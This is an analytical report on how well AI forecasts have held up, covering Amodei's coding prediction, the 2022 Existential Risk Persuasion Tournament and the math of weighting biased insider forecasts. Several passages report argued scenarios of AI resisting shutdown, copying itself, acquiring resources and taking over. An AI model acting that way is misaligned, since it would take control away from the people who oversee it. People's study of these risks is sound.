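Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. He now treats a rise from 2 to 4 percent as about the same size as a rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12. On the log-odds scale, going from 2 to 4 percent adds 0.71, 10 to 20 adds 0.81, and 10 to 12 adds only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a score rise by two points and expects another two points next year will therefore predict much too little progress. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

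Private information may still have helped insiders, particularly on questions about revenue and unreleased models. Most insiders with public predictions are company leaders who made them in interviews and speeches. Such predictions are harder to score than survey answers.

### Amodei's prediction about code

The best-known example comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said at a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. The transcript gives his exact words (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025), and the deadline for the first forecast was 10 September 2025.

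Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, he was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that companies were using more AI-written code, but the share was far below 90 percent. The Information also took the claim to cover the whole industry and asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade it, and the chatbot gave it an F.

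If he meant code at Anthropic, the prediction was closer to the truth but still did not come true on time. About seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote around half of the code that Anthropic staff merged (added to a shared codebase), and about 90 percent on a minority of teams. Counting all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away, would bring the company-wide figure closer to 90 percent than to 50. The estimate rested partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders could not easily check it.

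Amodei nevertheless said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether this meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research criticised him for not clearly correcting the record and pointed out that he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast.

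In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). If he was right, Anthropic passed 90 percent less than five months after the deadline, which fits Todd's rule of thumb. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said only that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of merged code in May, so the share may or may not have reached 90 percent.

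The same sentence can therefore count as a clear failure, a near miss or, for some teams, a success. Redwood Research interpreted Amodei as giving about a 65 percent chance that his prediction would come true at Anthropic within six months. It did not, so his Brier score on that reading is 0.65², or 0.42, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50 percent. An organiser has to choose an interpretation before calculating any score, and the score depends mostly on that choice.

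### Companies influence the results

Anthropic can also make a prediction about its own code come true by telling engineers to use Claude for everything and by counting code that nobody would have written without AI. Redwood Research notes that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, which raises AI's share without raising useful output by much. It guessed that even if AI really wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. An employee may forecast that share accurately because they know company policy rather than because they know how capable the next model will be.

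Companies affect the answers to other questions through what they publish. Some AI Digest respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, because such scores would attract scrutiny. They were wrong, and Epoch AI thinks this mistake partly explains why the median forecast was 20 points too low. An employee who knew their company's reporting plans would have had an advantage on that question even without seeing a score.

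Some predictions are hard to settle without the company's help. In April 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Only Meta can measure this, and it would first have to decide what counts as development. The words "probably" and "maybe" also make it hard to say what result would prove him wrong.

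Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70 or 80 percent confident that, in two to four years, AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work that a person can do on a computer. That window runs from March 2027 to March 2029, so the most important of his predictions cannot be judged yet. Murphy and colleagues report that most LEAP forecasts fall far short of such claims, but the experts' errors on benchmarks do not prove that they are wrong about this too.

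### Which predictions people choose to score

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) rates public predictions much lower than Todd does. By September 2026, the website had settled five of the eleven predictions it grades, which it calls the loudest about AI. Only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The four misses included Amodei's claim about code, Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

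Part of the difference comes from how they treat lateness. Yes-or-no grading counts a prediction that comes true four months late as just as wrong as one that never does, while Todd treats the delay as a small error. Selection also matters. People remember bold predictions, which are often bold because they are unlikely, so a list of the boldest claims will make leaders look less accurate than a list of everything they said.

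Selective recall of forecasts can also favour leaders. Amodei said in the same talk that he and others had predicted in 2019 that AI models would be earning billions of dollars and helping people write code within five years. That would be an impressive success, but he described the prediction afterwards, and people more readily recall the forecasts they got right. A fair record needs a full list of predictions, written down before anyone knows the results.

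Even a complete list of leaders' statements would not be a sample of staff forecasts. In Anthropic's survey, about 90 percent of its staff expected AI to carry out a study on its own by 2027. This result could be used to test the accuracy of staff forecasts, but only crudely, because the survey did not record probabilities.

### One fast period

From 2024 to 2026, AI progress was faster than in the preceding years, so anyone who habitually predicted fast progress did well. The questions were also closely related, because the same improvements in AI models raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened METR's time horizon and helped companies sell more. Someone who was right on all four may have made only one good judgement. If progress slows in 2027, the same habit would produce a run of errors.

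There is some evidence that forecasters persistently underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three of them. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in an older Metaculus tournament also underestimated benchmark scores, but they overestimated growth in computing power and research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Raising every outside forecast would have improved some of these forecasts and worsened others.

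The AI Digest survey also provides little evidence that people who expect fast progress forecast better. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected this later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's staff differ from the public partly in expecting rapid progress, so this result weakens the case for giving insiders more weight merely for that expectation.

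Some questions may never provide an independent test of insiders' accuracy. For LEAP's question about AGI, forecasters predict whether more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists, so they have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. If insiders are on the panel, they help decide whether their own forecasts were right.

### Capability and harm

None of these results shows who forecasts harm well. The closest test in the AI Digest survey was the set of questions about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium in 2025, and a 65 percent chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same. Both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, from medium to high, though respondents had given that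 only a 30 percent chance.

The average Brier score of those three median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, but these results contrast with their accurate FrontierMath forecast. A fourth question had no result, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks. The company that made the models in question decided the answer in all four cases.

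Even these ratings measured capability rather than harm. A high biological rating meant that the model could help a person with basic training create a threat, whether or not anyone had tried to.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have followed a different pattern from forecasts of benchmark scores. The AI Digest respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the result was about 0.6 percent. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. Amodei's 2025 warning about unemployment remains open until 2030, and it could prove quite wrong even if his forecast about code proves nearly right.

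A person can doubt an AI leader's dates and still put a high probability on serious harm. The Redwood Research article that rejected Amodei's claim about code put the chance of AI systems taking over the world within ten years at about 20 percent. Its author expected full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company only around 2032. Nobody has shown that the result of the code prediction helps an organiser choose between Amodei's and the author's views on catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats it as an open question whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term existential risk. The institute plans to study this as questions about 2030 resolve.

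## Why did domain experts and superforecasters disagree about existential risk?

The institute's question about short-term accuracy and existential risk comes from a tournament it ran in 2022. The participating AI experts gave a probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 that was about eight times as high as the superforecasters' estimate, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The experts expected advanced AI to arrive somewhat sooner, but the two groups disagreed more about how dangerous it would be once it existed.

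Most of this disagreement is about harm, where private information from AI laboratories helps least. The tournament did not compare lab insiders with outsiders, but its results show how much the mix of forecasters can affect a pooled forecast.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Hadshar, in an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute gave 89 superforecasters and 80 experts when it announced its first accuracy results (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The later count is more likely to be right, because Hadshar's own table includes AI risk forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

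Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and final stage, each team looked at another team's forecasts and could revise its own. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. For dates after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, an approach that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had recommended for questions without a timely outcome.

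The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar reports these median forecasts for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
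| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but only 0.02 percentage points higher. Their median for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters' and 2.6 points higher.

Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for other dangers, including nuclear weapons and disease, but the two groups disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, for all causes combined, the experts' median forecasts were 20 percent for a catastrophe by 2100 and 6 percent for extinction, compared with 9 and 1 percent for superforecasters.

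Domain experts also worry more than superforecasters about nuclear war, which owning shares in AI companies cannot explain. Self-selection may explain part of the difference, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend a career on it. Specialists may also know of ways a disaster could happen that generalists have not considered. Both explanations could apply to AI experts, whoever employs them.

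### Timing or danger?

Hadshar summarises the main arguments from the teams' write-ups. Participants with low forecasts doubted that AI could kill everyone. They argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. They also expected regulation to work and thought people would avoid giving AI control of critical systems.

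Participants with high forecasts argued that AI systems might improve themselves quickly, try to prevent people from shutting them down, and use up resources that humans need. They also argued that an AI might have to succeed only once, and they expected people to hand over critical systems to AI because that would be much more efficient.

The teams also argued about whether AI would become advanced enough in time, though the two groups were closer on this question. Hadshar's companion article on timelines reports that in a post-tournament survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13 percent chance that AGI would exist by 2070, while the median AI expert gave 20 percent. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar extent.

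The same survey asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. This assumption reduced the ratio between the medians from about nine to six, but the groups still disagreed much more about extinction than about AGI. The comparison is approximate because the original question asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey question did not specify a cause. Only 23 AI experts answered the survey question.

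If domain experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is, an employee who has seen an unreleased model could correct a superforecaster's estimate of when AGI will arrive without bringing the two groups much closer on the risk of extinction.

The groups agreed more about how to divide resources than about the probabilities. When the institute asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among several existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. Both also gave AI the largest share of $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on these risks, although on this question the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in the survey after the tournament. A funder deciding where to spend the next dollar might therefore have made the same decision with either group's advice, but a regulator with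 a fixed probability threshold might not have.

### Which group was more accurate?

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with these outcomes. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

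| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Experts expected an AI to win an olympiad gold medal in 2030, about five years too late, and superforecasters expected it in 2035, about ten years too late. If these forecasts are scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores are 0.84 for experts and 0.95 for superforecasters, both much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

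Experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But much the same improvements in language models probably produced all four, so the combined evidence is closer in strength to that of a single result.

Superforecasters were not selling AI or raising money for it, yet they made larger errors than the domain experts. Having no stake in a forecast removes one source of bias, but a forecaster can still lack knowledge of the subject or habitually expect slow change. The experts' better forecasts do not prove that they had private information, since they could have learned of faster progress from published papers.

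Although the experts had an advantage on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

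The experts' advantage on AI could disappear in an overall comparison that includes climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

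Individual participants failed to beat simple formulas that assumed either no change or a continuation of the existing trend. Many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly, which favored these formulas. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend-based one.

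The institute then checked whether participants with more accurate near-term forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. It divided them into four groups by accuracy and compared their risk forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasted risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result gives an organiser no reason to favour the pessimists or the optimists, but it does not prove that accuracy is irrelevant. Almost everyone scores well when an unlikely event does not happen, so questions about such events do little to show who forecasts better. The accuracy scores also combined AI with energy, nuclear weapons and other subjects, so a participant could have forecast AI unusually well and still received an ordinary score.

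### Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI

Some readers thought the groups had failed to converge because they had not discussed AI properly. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms. In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project to test this explanation and others.

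The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they chose the 22 participants. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to give a probability above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

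The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

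The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of those six attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The debate itself therefore seems to have had even less effect than these small changes suggest. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed.

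The groups also looked for cruxes, which in this project were questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. Most would resolve by 2030. For each crux, participants estimated the probability that the event in question would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. These two numbers and a participant's original forecast imply the probability of catastrophe if the event does not happen.

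Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. The participant thinks a certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, their forecast will fall to 6.2 percent. If it does not, their forecast will rise to 29.7 percent. The probability-weighted average of these two forecasts is the original 25 percent. The event is informative because the participant expects their forecast to change substantially in one direction or the other.

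One of the best questions for narrowing the groups' disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1 percent chance, but it would raise their forecast of catastrophe from about 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The concerned group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding.

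Even this crux would explain little of the disagreement. The researchers calculated that resolving it would, on average, reduce the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 to about 21.5 points, or by around 5 percent. Resolving several cruxes might reduce the gap further, but the cruxes overlap, and the researchers did not know how participants would respond to combinations of answers.

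The groups generally found different questions informative. Concerned participants mostly chose cruxes about alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Sceptics chose cruxes about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes for either group, so even a perfect forecast of next year's benchmark scores would have left most of the disagreement in place.

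Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted peers would suggest new evidence, though social pressure could also play a part. Either reason would mean that opinions within each group are not independent.

### What the sceptics and the concerned disagreed about

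Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95 percent of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90 percent chance and the concerned group 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable in that time. Much of their disagreement about 2100 was therefore about how soon disaster might come. This does not contradict the tournament survey, because "advanced AI" can mean different things. The sceptics expected AI to master most mental work this century but thought it would take centuries longer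 to gain power over humanity.

Definitions also affected the size of the gap. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 1 percent and the concerned group gave 32 percent. The concerned group's median was about 30 times the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times for an existential catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

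Readers of a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute disagreed about how to interpret the concerned group's long arguments. One suggested that the group's position required them, because people who predict a break with history have to offer a theory of why it will happen, while people who expect continuity can point to the past. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records should count against the person making the argument.

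The organisers chose the participants for their strong disagreement, so the two medians do not represent experts and superforecasters in general. The project's results are better evidence of what divided these 22 people than of how many others share either view.

### How many of the experts worked at AI laboratories?

The tournament's organisers said their experts included well-published researchers from leading industrial and academic laboratories, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and existential risk researchers at think tanks. Rosenberg and colleagues quote this description, which covers all the experts, not just those who forecast AI risk. It does not include the number who worked in industry, and those who did may have worked at laboratories that don't develop frontier models.

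It is unclear how many of the 30 AI experts were lab insiders. Their median therefore cannot be used as an insiders' median, and the gap between experts and superforecasters cannot be used to measure the effect of working at a lab.

Expertise, concern and financial interest can also occur separately. A university researcher may understand AI well without owning shares in an AI company or expecting a catastrophe. A think-tank researcher may be very worried about AI and have no financial interest in its success. An AI company's accountant may own valuable shares but know little about how models work. In the 2023 project, two of the sceptics were domain experts, and several concerned participants had strong public records of short-range forecasting.

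One reader of the institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers have a reason to overestimate the danger, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The reader thought superforecasters had less to lose by changing their minds. Excluding people with shares in AI companies would not remove this motive, which may be at least as strong in people who left an AI lab or never joined one.

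An organiser who took the tournament as evidence of insider bias could make a serious mistake. Giving AI experts less weight because they were more worried would also have given less weight to the group that forecast AI progress better. The tournament does not establish whether the experts were right about extinction, but it also does not support attributing their higher figures to a conflict of interest.

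### How the mix of forecasters sets the result

The next table uses the superforecasters' median forecast for 2100 in place of each superforecaster's own, and does the same for the AI experts with their median. The results are approximate because using individual forecasts would give somewhat different numbers.

| AI experts' share of the total weight | Extinction: mean | Extinction: log-odds average | Catastrophe: mean | Catastrophe: log-odds average |
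|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 1.04% | 0.64% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| 75% | 2.35% | 1.80% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 100% | 3% | 3% | 12% | 12% |

The 29 AI experts made up about a quarter of the people who answered the extinction question, so the tournament's mix was close to the second row. Suppose a government had decided to act if the risk of extinction reached 1 percent. With the tournament's mix, it would act if it used the mean but not if it used the log-odds average. With equal weight for each group, it would act using either. The difference would come from how many people the organiser had recruited from each group, since every individual forecast would be the same.

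The mix of participants affects the median differently, as the final forecasts of the 2023 project show. The sceptics' forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 2 percent, and the concerned group's from 2.4 to 55 percent. The median of all 22 forecasts is 2.2 percent, halfway between the sceptics' highest forecast and the concerned group's lowest. The mean is 12.1 percent.

One more sceptic would bring the median to 2 percent, and one more concerned participant would bring it to 2.4 percent. A larger majority on either side would pull the median further into that side's range, so with groups this far apart, the median mostly reflects the opinion of whichever group is larger. The mean changes steadily instead, by about 0.23 points for each percentage point of weight that moves from one group to the other.

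Excluding insiders can change a pool in the same way, even if they forecast no differently from other AI experts. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 29 AI experts had worked at frontier laboratories and the organiser removed them. AI experts' share of the pool would fall from 25 to 18 percent, and the mean in the approximate calculation would fall from 1.03 to 0.85 percent. The mean would fall because the pool had lost a third of its AI experts, not because removing them had corrected a bias. The organiser could avoid this by giving the remaining 19 more weight, so that AI experts still made up a quarter of the total.

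## How much weight does a biased but well-informed forecaster deserve?

Suppose insiders are better informed than outsiders but also more biased. If the two groups make unrelated errors, the most accurate pool always gives insiders some weight, however large their bias. That weight may be small, though, and giving insiders too much can produce a worse forecast than leaving them out. Excluding insiders is best when they only repeat public information with bias added.

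To find the best weight, the organiser can treat each group's average as a single forecast and work in log-odds. A group's error on a question is its average forecast minus the correct forecast, meaning the one an unbiased person with all the relevant evidence, public and private, would give. The outcome cannot be used as the correct forecast because an event that has happened has a probability of 1, and so infinite log-odds. A group's mean squared error is the average of its squared errors over many questions.

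### Where the errors come from

Take twenty outsiders and ten insiders who answer a long series of questions. The numbers are illustrative.

The outsiders' forecasts are too high as often as too low, so they have no average bias. Their pooled forecast has a mean squared error, B, of 0.41. Of this, 0.05 comes from individual differences (a variance of 1, divided by 20 people). The other 0.36 comes from mistakes that all the outsiders share, for example because none of them has seen a company's unpublished test results.

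The insiders' mean squared error, A, has three parts:

- Individual noise has a variance of 0.64. Averaging over ten people divides it by ten, which leaves 0.064.
- The insiders' shared bias is larger on some questions than on others. Its variance is 0.25, and averaging over people does not reduce it.
- The shared bias also has a mean. Across all the questions, insiders are too high by 0.5, which adds 0.5², or 0.25.

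Together these make A = 0.564. A bias of 0.5 in log-odds raises a correct forecast of 20 percent to 29 percent, and one of 50 percent to 62 percent.

The insiders are therefore less accurate than the outsiders as a group, and an organiser who wanted only the better group would drop them.

### The best share for insiders

Let w be the insiders' share of the total weight, so that the outsiders' share is 1 − w. The pooled error on any question is w times the insiders' error plus (1 − w) times the outsiders' error. If the two errors are independent, their product averages to zero over many questions, and the pool's mean squared error is

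w²A + (1 − w)²B.

With w = 0, this equals B. A small w lowers the second term by about 2wB but adds only w²A. A weight of 1 percent, for example, multiplies A by 0.0001. A small enough weight therefore always helps, even if A is very large.

The error is lowest where its slope, 2wA − 2(1 − w)B, is zero. Solving for w gives

w = B/(A + B),

and the pool's error is then AB/(A + B). This is always lower than both A and B.

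Bates and Granger made this method popular in 1969. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) explains that they chose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error, so the result can be no worse than the best single forecast. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) finds that a simple average of a larger group's forecasts is not always wise, but that some rule fixed in advance will make the group wise, even when members are biased and their errors are related.

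In the example, the insiders' best share is 0.41/0.974, or 42 percent. The pool's error is then 0.24, compared with 0.41 if the organiser excludes them. The table shows the effect of changing their mean bias while everything else stays the same.

| Insiders' mean bias | A | Best share for insiders | Error at best share | Error at equal split | Error if excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.314 | 57% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
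| 0.5 | 0.564 | 42% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 1.0 | 1.314 | 24% | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 2.564 | 14% | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Weighting the two groups equally gives an error of (A + B)/4, which is lower than the outsiders' error, B, only if the insiders' error, A, is less than 3B. Here 3B is 1.23, and A reaches it when the insiders' mean bias is about 0.96. That bias would raise a forecast that should be 20 percent to 39 percent.

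An organiser who does not know the best share can still improve on excluding insiders by giving them any share smaller than twice the best one, or 2B/(A + B). That limit is 84 percent when the mean bias is 0.5 and 28 percent when it is 1.5, so a cautious organiser who gives insiders a tenth of the weight improves the forecast in both cases.

These shares are for whole groups, so each person's weight depends on the group's size. At a mean bias of 0.5, the ten insiders have 42 percent of the weight and the twenty outsiders have 58 percent. Each insider then counts for about one and a half times as much as an outsider, despite the bias. At a mean bias of 1.5, each insider counts for about a third as much.

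### Correcting the bias before weighting

If the organiser knows the insiders' mean bias, subtracting it works better than reducing their weight. Subtraction brings the pool's error to 0.18 (the first row of the table), whether the original bias was 0.5 or 1.5. Down-weighting alone leaves the error at 0.24 or 0.35, because it shrinks the insiders' private information along with their bias.

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, recommend the same order for pooling in general, removing any bias from the forecasts before combining them. In some fields, removing bias can matter more than combining. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* adds a fraction of a pool's last error to its next forecast, which often improves the forecast more than combining did. However, this correction requires that errors persist from one forecast to the next and that the result of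 the first is known before the next is made. Many questions about AI risk take years to resolve, and the next question is often about something else.

Subtracting an estimate of the insiders' bias improves their forecast as long as the estimate is off by less than the size of the bias. If insiders are too high by 0.5, subtracting any amount between 0 and 1 helps. If they are too low by 0.5, subtracting 0.5 doubles their bias, and an equal split then has an error of 0.43, slightly worse than excluding them. An organiser who is unsure of the bias's direction should therefore reduce the insiders' weight rather than adjust their forecasts.

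### Why more insiders barely help

Recruiting more insiders reduces their individual noise but not their mean bias. If that bias is 0.5, one insider given the best share of the weight lowers the pool's error from 0.41 to 0.30. Ten insiders lower it to 0.24, and 1,000 lower it only to 0.23.

A large group of insiders can make the pool less accurate if the organiser weights every person equally. With a thousand insiders and twenty outsiders, the insiders would get 98 percent of the weight and the pool's error would be 0.48, higher than if all the insiders were excluded. The organiser can prevent this by setting each group's share of the weight before counting its members.

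Contact between colleagues may make the problem worse. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants revised their predictions after receiving information from their peers. People in groups that started with a larger shared bias made larger errors later, even after the researchers controlled for each person's own starting bias. They also gave more weight to what their peers said. The experiment did not involve AI companies, but it suggests that an organiser should collect insiders' forecasts before they discuss the question.

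### When both groups make the same mistakes

The calculation so far has assumed independent errors, but insiders and outsiders read many of the same papers and may extend the same trend too far. Let C be the average product of the two groups' errors. C is positive when the groups tend to be wrong in the same direction, and if neither group has a mean bias it is simply the covariance of their errors. The pool's error gains a third term, 2w(1 − w)C, and the best share becomes

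w = (B − C)/(A + B − 2C).

*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) gives an equivalent formula in terms of each forecast's bias and variance and the correlation between the two forecasts.

When A is 0.564, B is 0.41 and C is 0.2, the insiders' best share falls from 42 to 37 percent. The pool's error rises from 0.24 to 0.33, so including insiders is still worthwhile but helps about half as much.

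The best share reaches zero when C equals B. This happens if insiders know only what outsiders know and then add a bias of their own. A company spokesman who reads the public benchmark results and rounds them up would be an example. The insiders' error on every question is then the outsiders' error plus something unrelated to it, so the average product of the two errors is B. Radchenko and colleagues describe the same case, in which one forecast is a copy of the other with random noise added, and the copy gets no weight.

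If C is larger than B, the formula gives insiders a negative weight. This can happen when both groups are wrong in the same direction and insiders are further off. The best forecast then lies beyond the outsiders' figure, away from the insiders'. Suppose outsiders say 30 percent, insiders say 50 and the correct figure is 20. An organiser who knew about this pattern could take the insiders' higher answer as a sign that 30 was too high.

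Radchenko and colleagues warn that a small mistake in estimating the errors can greatly change the best weights in this region. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which excludes the forecasts concerned. That is a sensible default for a pool of AI forecasts, since an organiser would need very good data to justify moving a published figure away from what insiders said.

Errors in opposite directions have the reverse effect. Suppose insiders' forecasts are too high by 0.5 on average and outsiders' are too low by 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged. The outsiders' error rises to 0.66 and C is −0.25. The insiders' best share is 53 percent, and the pool's error is 0.18, little more than a quarter of what it would be without the insiders.

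Wang and colleagues note that such opposite errors are desirable but rare, because forecasters usually rely on overlapping information and similar methods. Forecasts of AI capability may be an exception, at least for laboratory leaders, whose recent predictions tended to err in the opposite direction from most other people's. There is no comparable evidence about forecasts of harm.

### Private information against bias

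The formula becomes simpler if insiders know everything outsiders know and something more. Let R be the error that would remain in an unbiased forecast based on everything the insiders know. Outsiders lack the private information, which adds an amount P to their error, so B = R + P. Insiders have that information, but their bias and noise add an amount D, so A = R + D. The two groups have only R in common, so C = R. Substituting these into the formula gives the insiders' best share as

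w = P/(P + D).

Insiders should get half the weight if their private information would reduce the error by as much as their bias and noise increase it. They should get none if they have no private information (P is zero), and all of it if they have no bias or noise (D is zero), because outsiders then have nothing to add.

The same insiders can therefore deserve very different weights on different questions. Suppose D is 0.3 on both of the following questions. If test results would remove 0.3 of the error in a forecast about next year's model, insiders should get half the weight on that question. If the same results would remove only 0.02 of the error in a forecast of how much damage the model will do, insiders should get about 6 percent of the weight.

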